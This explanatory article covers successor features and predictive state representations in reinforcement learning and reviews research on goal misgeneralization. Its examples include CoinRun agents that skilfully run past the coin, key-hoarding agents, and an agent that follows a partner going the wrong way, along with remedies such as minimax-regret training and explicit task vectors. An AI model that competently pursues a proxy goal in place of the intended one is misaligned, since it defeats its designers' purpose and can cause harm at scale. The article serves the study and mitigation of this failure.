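# Predictive state representations and whether learned goals generalize as intended

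## What is a predictive representation, and when has a goal generalized as intended?

A predictive representation describes a situation by what is likely to come after it. For example, a commuter may know a railway platform only as the place where trains leave for the airport. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience are interested in such representations because an agent that already knows where its behaviour leads should be able to take on a new goal just by working out which of those outcomes are now worth having. Whether it then pursues the intended goal depends on how it stores its predictions and how it learns what the new goal is.

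### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, a designer uses reward to train an agent to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action, and arrives in a next state, where it may receive a numerical reward. The dynamics of the environment are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

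The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count than earlier ones. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 is worth 1 on the next arrival, 0.5 on the arrival after that, then 0.25, and so on. The value of a state under a policy is the sum of the discounted rewards the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. The value of an action, or Q, is the same sum for an agent that takes this action first and follows the policy afterwards. An agent with correct Q values for the best policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q.

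*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) surveys two classical kinds of agent, which respond differently when the reward changes. A model-based agent learns the dynamics and works through possible futures before it acts. It can cope with a new reward at once, but the computation is slow. A model-free agent can store the values themselves, which lets it act fast. But each stored value is a total of future rewards, and the agent can't replace the old reward in that total with the new one, so it has to learn again. Predictive representations are a compromise between the two. The agent stores the answers to certain questions about the future, such as how often it will be in a given room. This makes it faster than a model-based agent, but it handles other questions badly or not at all.

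### A corridor with three rooms

*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the best-known representation of this kind, the successor representation. It is based on the idea that two states should be treated similarly to the extent that similar states follow them. For each state, the successor representation, M, lists the discounted number of future visits to every other state under a given policy.

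For example, suppose an agent walks along a corridor from room A to room B to room C and then stays in C, with each step there counting as another visit. Let γ be 0.5, and count visits from the next state onward. Starting in A, the agent visits B once, with weight 1, so M(A,B) = 1. It then visits C with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to M(A,C) = 1. Starting in B, it visits C with weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so M(B,C) = 2.

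| Starting room | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The value of a room is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the reward in the corresponding room. With a reward of 1 only in C, the values of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 2. If the reward moves to B, the same table gives 1, 0 and 0. With 3 in B and 1 in C, it gives 4, 2 and 2. When the rewards change, multiplying the table by the new list of rewards corrects every value without the agent taking another step in the corridor.

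Nor does the agent need a map to build the table. It can learn M by the same trial and error by which model-free agents learn values, treating a visit as if it were a reward. The rule is that the prediction for a state should equal what the next arrival brings, plus γ times the prediction from there. For M(A,C) the next arrival is in B, which brings no visit to C, and the prediction from B is 2, so the answer is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, as before. (Some authors also count the visit that the agent is making now, among them Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. That turns the first row into 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Nothing of substance hangs on the choice, but the two conventions do not mix.)

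The table is correct for only one policy and one set of dynamics. Suppose a side door in B opens on a passage with a room D at the far end, and the agent's policy never goes that way and would turn back even if the agent were placed in the passage. Then M(A,D) = 0. If the reward moves to D, the multiplication gives A a value of 0, which is correct for the old policy but doesn't tell us A's value under the best one. The policy makes a large difference even for places the agent sometimes reaches. In a small maze that Carvalho and colleagues use as an illustration, the discounted number of visits to one square is 0.16 if the agent wanders at random and 0.66 if it takes the shortest path to its goal. The table also becomes wrong if the dynamics change, for example if a builder walls up the door between B and C.

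### Features and task vectors

Counting visits to each state is impractical when there are very many states, and an agent that sees through a camera may never encounter exactly the same state twice. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) replaces states with features, φ, which are numbers that describe what the agent encounters. Suppose room A has neither water nor food, room B has a bowl of water, and room C has a bowl of water and a plate of food. If the first number stands for water and the second for food, then φ(A) = (0, 0), φ(B) = (1, 0) and φ(C) = (1, 1).

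The successor features, ψ, are the discounted sum of the features the agent expects to meet under its policy, again counted from the next state. From A, the agent makes one discounted visit to B and one to C, so ψ(A) = (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). From B, it makes two discounted visits to C, so ψ(B) = 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2).

The agent's goal is represented separately by the task vector w, which gives the worth of each feature in the current task. The reward in a room is r = φ·w, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Because discounting and adding are linear operations, the same weights also give the long-run value, Q = ψ·w. (Each room in the corridor allows only one action, so a state and its action have the same value.) For a thirsty agent with w = (1, 0), rooms A and B are both worth 2. For a hungry one with w = (0, 1), A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. Barreto and colleagues describe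 similar cases, such as an animal whose desire for food and water changes with its needs, or a firm whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods, which correspond to w, change.

If the agent has a separate feature for each state, ψ is the successor representation. With fewer features than states, r = φ·w becomes a real assumption, because some rewards can't be written that way. Barreto and colleagues point out that the assumption is formally not restrictive, since the reward itself can always be made a feature. But the designer can do this only for rewards known in advance, and the reason to use the method is to handle rewards that nobody had thought of when the agent's features were chosen.

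Current systems use the same linear form. A behavioral foundation model is an agent trained without rewards in one environment that can then immediately produce a policy for a new reward. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the standard way to give such an agent a task, which is to use least squares to find the task vector w whose φ·w is closest to a given reward function. The fit is exact only if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, but the agent acts on the resulting task vector either way.

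An agent can use successor features for one policy to evaluate that policy on a new task, but it usually needs them for several policies to act well on the task. In each state, it can then take the action with the highest value for the new task under any of these policies, a rule called generalized policy improvement.

The agent stores its predictions in ψ and its goal in w, and changing one leaves the other unchanged. This appeals to people who worry about the goals of trained agents, because the goal is a short list of numbers that a designer can read and replace. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe a similar split in the safety literature. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they remark that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of the dynamics, and its goals to its understanding of the reward function.

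The separation between facts and goals is only rough. ψ is a prediction under a policy, which the agent typically learned while pursuing an earlier goal. The features are also designed or trained for some range of goals. Earlier goals can therefore influence ψ, which was supposed to represent only facts.

### Two ideas with nearly the same name

The established term "predictive state representation" means something different, a description of the agent's situation by the probabilities of what it will observe if it takes certain actions. Suppose the corridor is dark, so that the agent can't see which room it is in and only feels a bump when it walks into the end wall of C. It could still describe its situation with two probabilities. The first is the probability of a bump if it steps forward once, and the second is the probability of no bump and then a bump if it steps forward twice. These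 are 0 and 0 in A, 0 and 1 in B, and 1 and 0 in C. The two probabilities are enough to identify the room, so the agent doesn't need the concept of a room.

In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh call a sequence of actions and observations a test. They represent an agent's state as a list of probabilities for a few tests, chosen so that the probability of every other test can be calculated from theirs. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2012) stress that everything in this description is observable, whereas the usual models of partly hidden systems assume states that nobody can observe.

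A successor representation, by contrast, assumes that the agent knows its state, and predicts visits under one policy. The tests in a predictive state representation concern what would happen under any sequence of actions, so they summarize the environment as a whole, a difference that Barreto and colleagues also note. Littman and colleagues deal only with prediction and leave out reward. A predictive state representation therefore has no goal that could generalize well or badly unless it is combined with something like a task vector.

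The literature does not always distinguish predictive state representations from successor representations. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) calls the successor representation "a predictive state representation", which is a reasonable description but also the technical term for the other idea. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) combines the two by building successor features on top of predictive states, because such a state is already a prediction about the future. But the two fail in different ways. An agent in the dark corridor can misjudge where it is, while an agent with a successor representation can know where it is and still rely on a policy or on doors that no longer work.

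### What "as intended" means

According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), safe generalization requires an agent to act capably in new situations and to use that capability for the goal its designer intended. A goal has therefore generalized as intended when the agent performs well on the reward its designer intended, in situations and combinations that were absent from training.

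An agent can face a new situation, where the task stays the same but the corridor has changed. It can also face a new combination of weights in familiar rooms, as when it must now find food while keeping away from water. Research on wrong goals has mostly looked at new situations, while successor features were invented for new combinations, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

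Failure also comes in two kinds. Suppose a bakery apprentice fetches the fresh loaves every morning, and they have always been on the top shelf. One day the fresh loaves are on the bottom shelf and yesterday's are on top. If the apprentice bends down for the fresh loaves and drops the tray, that is a capability failure. If the apprentice brings yesterday's loaves from the top shelf without a mishap, that is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit, in a new situation, of a goal other than the one intended in training. Until that day, fetching the fresh loaves and fetching whatever was on the top shelf would have received the same feedback, because they were the same loaves. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this kind of failure can arise even when the designer's specification is correct and the agent received correct feedback throughout.

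Published definitions disagree about whether an apprentice who cannot tell fresh bread from stale has learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues say an agent has the wrong goal if it earns little of the intended reward while its behaviour looks more like pursuing some goal than following a fixed routine. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent was capable of the intended task in the new situation. They provisionally define an agent as capable if it could learn to do the task well with little further tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. The apprentice has the wrong goal under the first definition, but under the second the answer depends on how quickly the apprentice could be taught the difference. The disagreement matters for agents with successor features, which can similarly fail to detect anything their features leave out.

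An incompetent agent and one that competently pursues the wrong goal need different remedies. The first mostly has accidents, whereas the second can, as Langosco and colleagues warn, use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that better knowledge of the dynamics would normally make a planning agent more competent, but if the agent's model of the reward is biased, the same improvement makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal. A more accurate ψ therefore doesn't help when w is wrong, and may do harm. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) study the wider problem of predicting an agent's goals in new environments from its training history, which they call goal generalisation.

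### Where an error can enter

Di Ventura and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse an agent with successor features can do on a new task than the best policy for that task. The limit is a weighted sum of three quantities: the distance from the new task vector to the nearest one for which the agent has stored a policy, the gap between the true reward and φ·w, and the error in the learned ψ. The gap between the true reward and φ·w can have two quite different causes, so it is better to count four sources of loss.

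The agent's features may be too coarse. If they detect water but do not distinguish fresh from salt, no task vector can specify a preference for fresh water, and the agent will skilfully seek either kind.

Even with adequate features, the agent may infer the wrong task vector. Suppose the designer wants food, and the agent's only evidence is a reward of 1 in room C, which holds both food and water. The weights (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) all fit that evidence exactly. One visit to room B, where there is water but no reward, would show that only food is rewarded.

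The agent can also fail because of its stored policies. Suppose the features and the task vector are right, and the only food is in room D, at the end of the side passage. None of the agent's policies leads down that passage, so the agent predicts no food even after a first step through the side door, and it goes past. An onlooker might well conclude that the agent does not care about food.

Finally, the predictions themselves may be wrong. The agent may have learned ψ badly, or learned it before the builder walled up room C. It will then choose actions to bring about outcomes that do not follow from them.

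A wrong task vector is the clearest case of a wrong goal, while false predictions are usually a lack of knowledge. Coarse features and missing policies are harder to classify because both can look like a preference from outside. It is also hard to remove one error without introducing another. Di Ventura and colleagues compared several methods in a grid world of 104 states, small enough to compute each source of error exactly. They found that total error was comparable across methods, which differed mainly in where the error arose.

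## When do trained agents adopt the wrong goal?

The agents in the best-known experiments on wrong goals were neural networks that chose moves from screen images. They had no task vector, and any goal they had was somewhere inside the network. Since at least 2016, people had worried in online discussions that such an agent might do well in training while pursuing something its designers did not intend, but no experiment had shown this until Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations. They originally called the problem "objective robustness failure" and later took the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, who added further cases in 2022.

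### The coin at the end of the level

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across ten training runs with different random seeds.

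The coin did have some effect on the trained agents. They missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, even counting the times such an agent would bump into it by accident.

Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 0 to 20% of the levels. The failure was already much rarer at 2%, and larger shares reduced it further. They tested nothing between 0 and 2%, so an even smaller share might have been enough in this game.

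The original agents' behavior fit both "go right" and "go to the wall". To tell which goal they had learned, Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. These agents also had two networks, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that guides the actor's training by estimating how valuable each state is. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to those values. The two parts of a single agent had therefore learned two different wrong goals. This makes it risky to infer an agent's goal from its internal values, because an observer who looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

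### Why more reward would not have helped

In every training level, an agent that goes for the coin and an agent that goes right end up in the same place with the same 10 points. Reward is the agent's only evidence of what its designers want, so another 200 million training steps would not have separated the two goals. Which goal the agent learns then depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour proxies, stand-in goals that coincide with the intended one in training, when they are simpler to detect or when the agent encounters them more often. For example, an agent can run to the right without recognizing coins.

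Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both goals in every training situation. If the two goals diverge badly in other situations, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, then it may return one that pursues the wrong goal in those situations. This result follows almost directly from the definitions.

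The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour outweighed shape. Brown and Young later ran experiments with a different maze and a different network, and mostly found the reverse.

An agent can adopt the wrong goal even when that goal does not perfectly match the intended one in training. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always scarce and worth picking up. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were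 useless.

Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid world with apples, monsters and shields. Collecting an apple earns 1 point, hitting a monster loses 1, and a shield earns nothing but protects the agent and destroys the monster that hits it. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters well before the end of a long episode, after which shields are useless. The agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting them anyway, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

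In this case the agent had the evidence it needed, because it had received points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that collected shields did well enough in 25 steps that training gave it little incentive to change.

### Making rare levels count

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, defines "well enough" mathematically. For example, a mouse might search mazes for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. A maze is *telling* if a mouse that pursues the proxy perfectly can do badly at the intended goal, as happens when the cheese is somewhere else.

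Suppose 1 maze in 100 is telling, and the return from any maze lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing in 99 mazes and at most 1 in the last, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. In practice, training stops at some distance ε from the best average, so if ε is 0.01 or more, training can end with this mouse. Theorem 1 generalizes the example. Whenever the share of telling levels in training, α, is no larger than ε, at least one policy within ε of the best training average is optimal for the proxy after deployment. If a share β of the deployment levels are telling, and each can reduce its return by C or more, this policy falls short of the best by more than βC. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it again depends on the inductive bias.

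Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing the training objective to minimax regret. A policy's regret in a level is the gap between its return and the best possible return there. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to make that regret small. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary will pick mazes with the cheese elsewhere, however rare such mazes were originally.

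Theorem 2 guarantees that this works if training succeeds. Because the agent sees the whole maze, some policy acts optimally in every maze and so has no regret on any of them. If training comes within ε of that policy, the agent's regret is at most ε on the adversary's worst selection of levels, and therefore on every other selection, including those in deployment.

The experiments used three grid worlds: one with the cheese usually in the corner, one with the cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. The share of telling levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training on random levels produced agents with the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner world and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish world. The share needed therefore depends on the environment, and the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun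 is not a general rule.

Regret-based training did better in most cases. One method stores and replays levels on which the agent's estimated regret was high. Another also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner world, every regret-based variant still produced the intended goal when only 1% of the levels distinguished it from the wrong one. The editing method did so in all three worlds and at every share of such levels above zero, provided it was given the agent's exact regret.

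That proviso is serious because Abdel Sadek and colleagues got exact regrets by solving each maze with a graph algorithm, which is hardly an option for a household robot. The practical alternative is to treat the highest return the agent has ever had on a level as the best possible. In Keys and Chests, this estimate was so inaccurate that the editing method did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high return by luck when chests are scarce, so the adversary had a poor estimate of how much return the agent was missing.

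If no training level distinguishes the intended goal from a wrong one, regret-based training helps only when the adversary's edits can create levels that do, and someone has specified the correct reward for those levels. Regret is also a crude measure of harm because it is a distance from the best possible result. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that such distances do not separate a merely suboptimal outcome from a catastrophic one.

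### What counts as a wrong goal?

Researchers agree about the coin agent but not about the definition that makes it a case of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. If it is pursuing some reward function R, the probability of the path is

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R),

where the sum runs over possible reward functions and η(R) is the prior probability of each. If it is merely a "device" that follows a fixed rule from observations to actions, the probability is a similar sum over possible rules. The agent's behaviour counts as the pursuit of a goal, which their definition requires, if the first probability is higher than the second.

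Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on artificial paths in a small grid. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the goal's old position. The probability was about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and wandered at random everywhere else. The definition sorted these cases correctly, but Langosco and colleagues concede that in a large environment the calculations become intractable and nobody knows what prior to use. For the game-playing agents, they only named a plausible proxy that fitted the behaviour.

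Shah and colleagues' definition adds the test of capability but does not require the agent to represent a goal internally. An agent meets the definition if someone can view its behaviour as performing some other task well, and several such descriptions may fit at once.

Friedl and colleagues offer the strictest definition. The agent must be optimal for the intended goal in all training situations, and in the new ones it must be optimal for some other goal and very far from optimal for the intended one. This is precise enough to prove theorems with, but few trained networks are optimal at anything. Langosco and colleagues report that their key collector occasionally noticed the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to pick them up. This looks like both a wrong goal and a lack of skill, since the agent was trying to get keys, which was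 not the intended goal, and was bad at it. Friedl and colleagues' definition excludes this case because it requires the agent to pursue the wrong goal optimally.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is more sceptical. It concludes that the examples up to that time conclusively showed wrong goals only in the behavioural sense, and that such examples are often hard to tell from failures of capability. It also allows that the distinction between behaving as if one had a wrong goal and really having one may be misplaced, since a capable system would do the same damage either way. That seems right for estimating how much harm to expect, but someone who wants to repair an agent needs to know more than its behaviour. For example, "go right" and "go to the wall" produced the same behaviour until the experiment with the walk-through wall.

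### Predicting a goal from its training history

Brown and Young measure what agents prefer in unfamiliar situations and try to predict those preferences from how the agents were trained. They avoid much of this dispute because they don't ask whether a goal is wrong.

Brown and Young's agents move through random 8-by-8 mazes, which they see as coloured pictures. Each maze contains one goal object, with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). An agent earns 1 point for reaching it and loses 0.1 points for every other step, and episodes last at most 200 steps. Brown and Young trained 12 agents for 3 million steps each, one for every combination of colour and shape. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the 8 red or black objects. This added 96 agents trained on two goals in succession, for a total of 108. For the second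 part of the study, they trained 190 more agents with decoy objects in many of the mazes, which brought the total to 298.

Each test maze contained two objects. With green and two more shapes, none of which had ever been part of a goal, there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairings. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pairing, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

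The agents had consistent preferences between objects, such as a green ring and a black plus, even though nothing in their training required it. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairings to give every object a score for each agent, similar to a chess player's Elo rating. In the remaining quarter, leaving aside near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often 89.73% of the time. An agent whose preferences went in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, would not be predictable in this way.

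On average, the agents' preferences depended more on shape than on colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Agents were most drawn to crosses and least drawn to black, which was also the colour of the maze walls.

Agents also kept their early goals after training on new ones. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, though neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the first also interfered with learning the second. If an agent had already trained on a red diamond, training on a red cross mostly increased its preference for red, and its preference for crosses ended up much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross.

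### Latent policy gradients

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young built a simple model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. These numbers determine a weight for each feature, and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. The model agent is more likely to go to an object with a higher value, but it can also reach nothing, an option whose value is always zero.

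The model then follows the same training history as the real agent. In each stage, it adjusts the ten numbers in small steps, in the direction that most increases the chance of reaching the current goal. Another term in the objective stops the adjustment once the goal's value reaches a set level, because real agents never become perfectly reliable. The next stage starts with the numbers from the end of the previous one.

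For example, if all features are equally easy to learn, the weights start at zero, and training stops when the goal object is worth 1, then training on a red diamond gives red and diamond weights of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red cross, it is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Training then splits the remaining 0.5 equally between red and cross.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
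| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The middle row contains all the effects of the second stage. Diamond keeps its weight because nothing in the new task reduces it. Red's weight increases, and cross gets only half the weight it would have had without the earlier training. Swapping the two stages also swaps the weights of diamond and cross, so the order matters. With a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no features, all four features end at a weight of 0.5 in either order. Consistent with this, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order in such cases.

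Some real features are easier to learn than others, so the full model includes a table of how readily agents learn each feature and how much training on one feature affects the learning of others. Brown and Young fitted this table and two other numbers to the choices of all 298 agents. In the fitted model, an agent trained on a red cross assigns about two thirds of the goal's value to the shape.

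The model correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.71% of cases that were not near-ties, or 79.03% when Brown and Young ignored how often the agent reached neither object. They had fitted the model to the same data, but its error grew by only about 1% on held-out agents. More impressively, a version fitted only to agents with one training stage still predicted the choices of agents with two, and did so much better than a version based only on the latest goal. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order has a real but small effect.

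These results come from one type of network and one learning algorithm in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history. Adding up features may also be too simple. Even when Brown and Young chose the best possible feature weights for each agent, the fit was clearly worse than when they gave every object its own score, so some of the agents' preferences depended on particular combinations of colour and shape.

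### What would change if the goal were explicit?

The feature weights in this model play the same role as a task vector, but Brown and Young had to infer them by watching each agent play 27,600 episodes. In all these experiments, the goal is implicit in the policy, and the agent receives no statement of the intended goal at test time.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent, built by another group, that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It was often accompanied by a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that went in the wrong order, the agent followed it just as closely and did far worse than if it had moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information that something was wrong, but it had never learned to use that information to choose between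 following and exploring.

One response is to make the policy readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that learned a decision tree as its policy in a grid world where the target was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Reading the tree shows that it solves this one layout and contains no general rule for finding the target. This kind of inspection works for small trees. With an explicit task vector, the designer would instead specify the goal separately from the policy.

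Suppose the coin game had two features, one for touching the coin and one for reaching the right end. In training the two always occur together, like the food and water in room C, so any pair of weights that adds up to 10 fits the rewards. A network settles on one of these pairs, and the designer doesn't see which. A designer who can set the weights to (10, 0) removes the ambiguity. If the coin is later placed on a ledge halfway through the level, touching it there is worth 10 and reaching the right end is worth nothing. The agent's actions will also match its values, unlike at the walk-through wall, as long as it always takes the action with the highest ψ·w. If the designer trains a separate actor to approximate that choice, the actions and values can diverge again.

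An explicit vector of weights would also make it easier for an agent to represent uncertainty about its goal. Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep every solution that fits its training and defer to a human when those solutions lead to different actions. This takes a lot of compute when each solution is a whole network, and it can make the agent too cautious to be useful. With two features, the candidates are just the pairs of weights that add up to 10, and the agent can calculate where they lead to different actions. It could then ask a human what to do as soon as it saw the coin on the ledge.

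Some planning agents set themselves explicit targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a component which evaluates those targets can reject misgeneralized ones before the agent acts on them. But the evaluation concerns whether and how the agent can reach a target, so it would not rule out an unintended target that is reachable, such as the right end of a CoinRun level.

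However, the sources of error from the previous section would remain. An agent that learned its features in the original levels may have a single feature for both the coin and the right end of the level. An agent whose stored policies all run to the right may run past the coin even with the correct task vector, like the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained.

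## When is a new mixture of known goals pursued correctly?

A designer who can set the task vector can ask for mixtures of goals that the agent never trained on, such as food without water. The agent can read the new weights immediately, but finding behaviour to match them is harder because all its predictions are about policies it learned for other tasks.

Barreto and colleagues introduced generalized policy improvement, together with successor features, to get new behaviour out of old policies. It works as follows:

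1. The agent learns a good policy for each of several training tasks and stores them all.
2. For each stored policy, it learns ψ for every state and action. These are the features it can expect if it takes that action now and follows that policy afterwards.
3. When a new task arrives, the agent multiplies every ψ by the new w. This gives a table with the value of each action under each old policy, for the new task.
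4. It takes the action with the highest value in the table, whichever policy that value belongs to. In the next state it looks up the table again.

The agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w, where *i* runs over the stored policies. The last two steps require no practice on the new task, and people seem to do something similar in some experiments.

### Why the result is never worse than the best stored policy

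If the agent uses this rule only once, it takes the action with the highest value in the table and then follows the stored policy that value belongs to. If its predictions are correct, it earns that value, which is at least as much as any stored policy would have earned from the same state.

If the agent uses the rule again in the next state, it keeps its current policy unless another entry in the table is higher, so the second use can't reduce its return. The same is true of every later use. An agent that uses the rule at every step therefore does at least as well, from any state, as the best of its stored policies. If the values in the table can be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1−γ).

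The agent can also do better than any of its stored policies. Suppose a robot has one policy that picks all the apples in an orchard and then stops, and another that collects all the bottles in a shed and then stops. Its new task rewards both. After picking the last apple, the robot predicts that it would collect nothing more under the apple policy and a shed full of bottles under the bottle policy, so it goes to the shed. It ends up with both apples and bottles, which it would not have done by following either policy alone.

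Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms and three classes of object. Every 20,000 steps they began a new task by drawing a random reward between −1 and 1 for each class, for a total of 250 tasks. The successor-feature agent's average return was more than double that of an agent that reused its old policies without successor features. That second agent's return was about twice that of an agent that started afresh on each task. All three agents kept learning during each task, so the successor-feature agent's lead wasn't due only to what it could do at the start.

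Their other experiment came closer to testing goals that the agent had not practiced. A simulated arm with two joints had 12 possible targets and trained on four of them. As it learned these, it also got better at reaching the other eight. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so during training it also learned to predict its distance from the other eight. Each task had only one target, so the experiment did not test mixtures.

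### Three tracks

An agent can pursue a mixture incorrectly even when every number in the table is correct. Suppose a collecting robot stands at a fork where three tracks begin. The apples and bottles on each track lie behind a one-way gate, and the trip ends at the end of the track. The robot trained once with a reward for apples alone and once with a reward for bottles alone, so it has one policy that takes the apple track and one that takes the bottle track. Discounting is slight enough to ignore, except that the robot prefers to get the same reward sooner.

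| Track | Apples, bottles | Value for w = (1, 1) | Value for w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple track (stored) | 10, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Bottle track (stored) | 0, 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Middle track (untrained) | 7, 7 | 14 | 0 |

If the designer wants the robot to collect apples and avoid bottles, w is (1, −1), and the robot correctly takes the apple track. It never trained on a task with a negative weight, but one of its old policies is optimal for this task. If the designer wants both equally, w is (1, 1), and the robot collects either ten apples or ten bottles, earning 10 when it could have earned 14.

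The robot's table includes a step onto the middle track, but the value listed for that step is what the robot would get if it followed one of its old policies afterwards. Both policies would turn back before the gate, so the step looks like a short detour on the way to ten apples or ten bottles. If the robot started right in front of the middle gate, it would go through, because a single step would then commit it to the seven apples and seven bottles.

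The goal is correct but the repertoire is too small, as with the food at the end of the side passage. The designer can repair this capability failure by training a policy for the middle track, without changing w. In this example, the failure is also limited to tasks where both weights are positive and neither is more than 7/3 times the other, because the middle track is best only in those tasks.

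### How large the loss can be

Barreto and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy for the new task. If it has stored an optimal policy for each of the training tasks w₁, w₂ and so on, then

best value − agent's value ≤ 2/(1−γ) × (φ_max × minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

The term minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new task vector to the nearest trained one. For the robot, the distance from (1, 1) to (1, 0) is 1. The reward for a step can differ between the two tasks by at most this distance times φ_max, the greatest possible length of the feature vector at any step. If the robot picks up at most one object per step, φ_max is 1.

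The approximation error ε is the largest error in any value in the table. The factor 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + … and adds up a small loss repeated at every step. The factor of 2 is there because a change of weights can both reduce the old policy's return and increase the best policy's return.

With γ = 0.99 and perfect predictions, the formula limits the robot's loss on (1, 1) to 200, but its actual loss is less than 4. The limit is also 200 for (1, −1), because that vector is just as far from (1, 0), but the robot loses nothing there. Doubling the reward for apples, from (1, 0) to (2, 0), also gives a distance of 1, although the best policy stays the same. A designer therefore can't use the formula to tell which mixtures will go wrong. It does guarantee that the loss becomes small when the new task is close enough to a trained one and the predictions are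 good.

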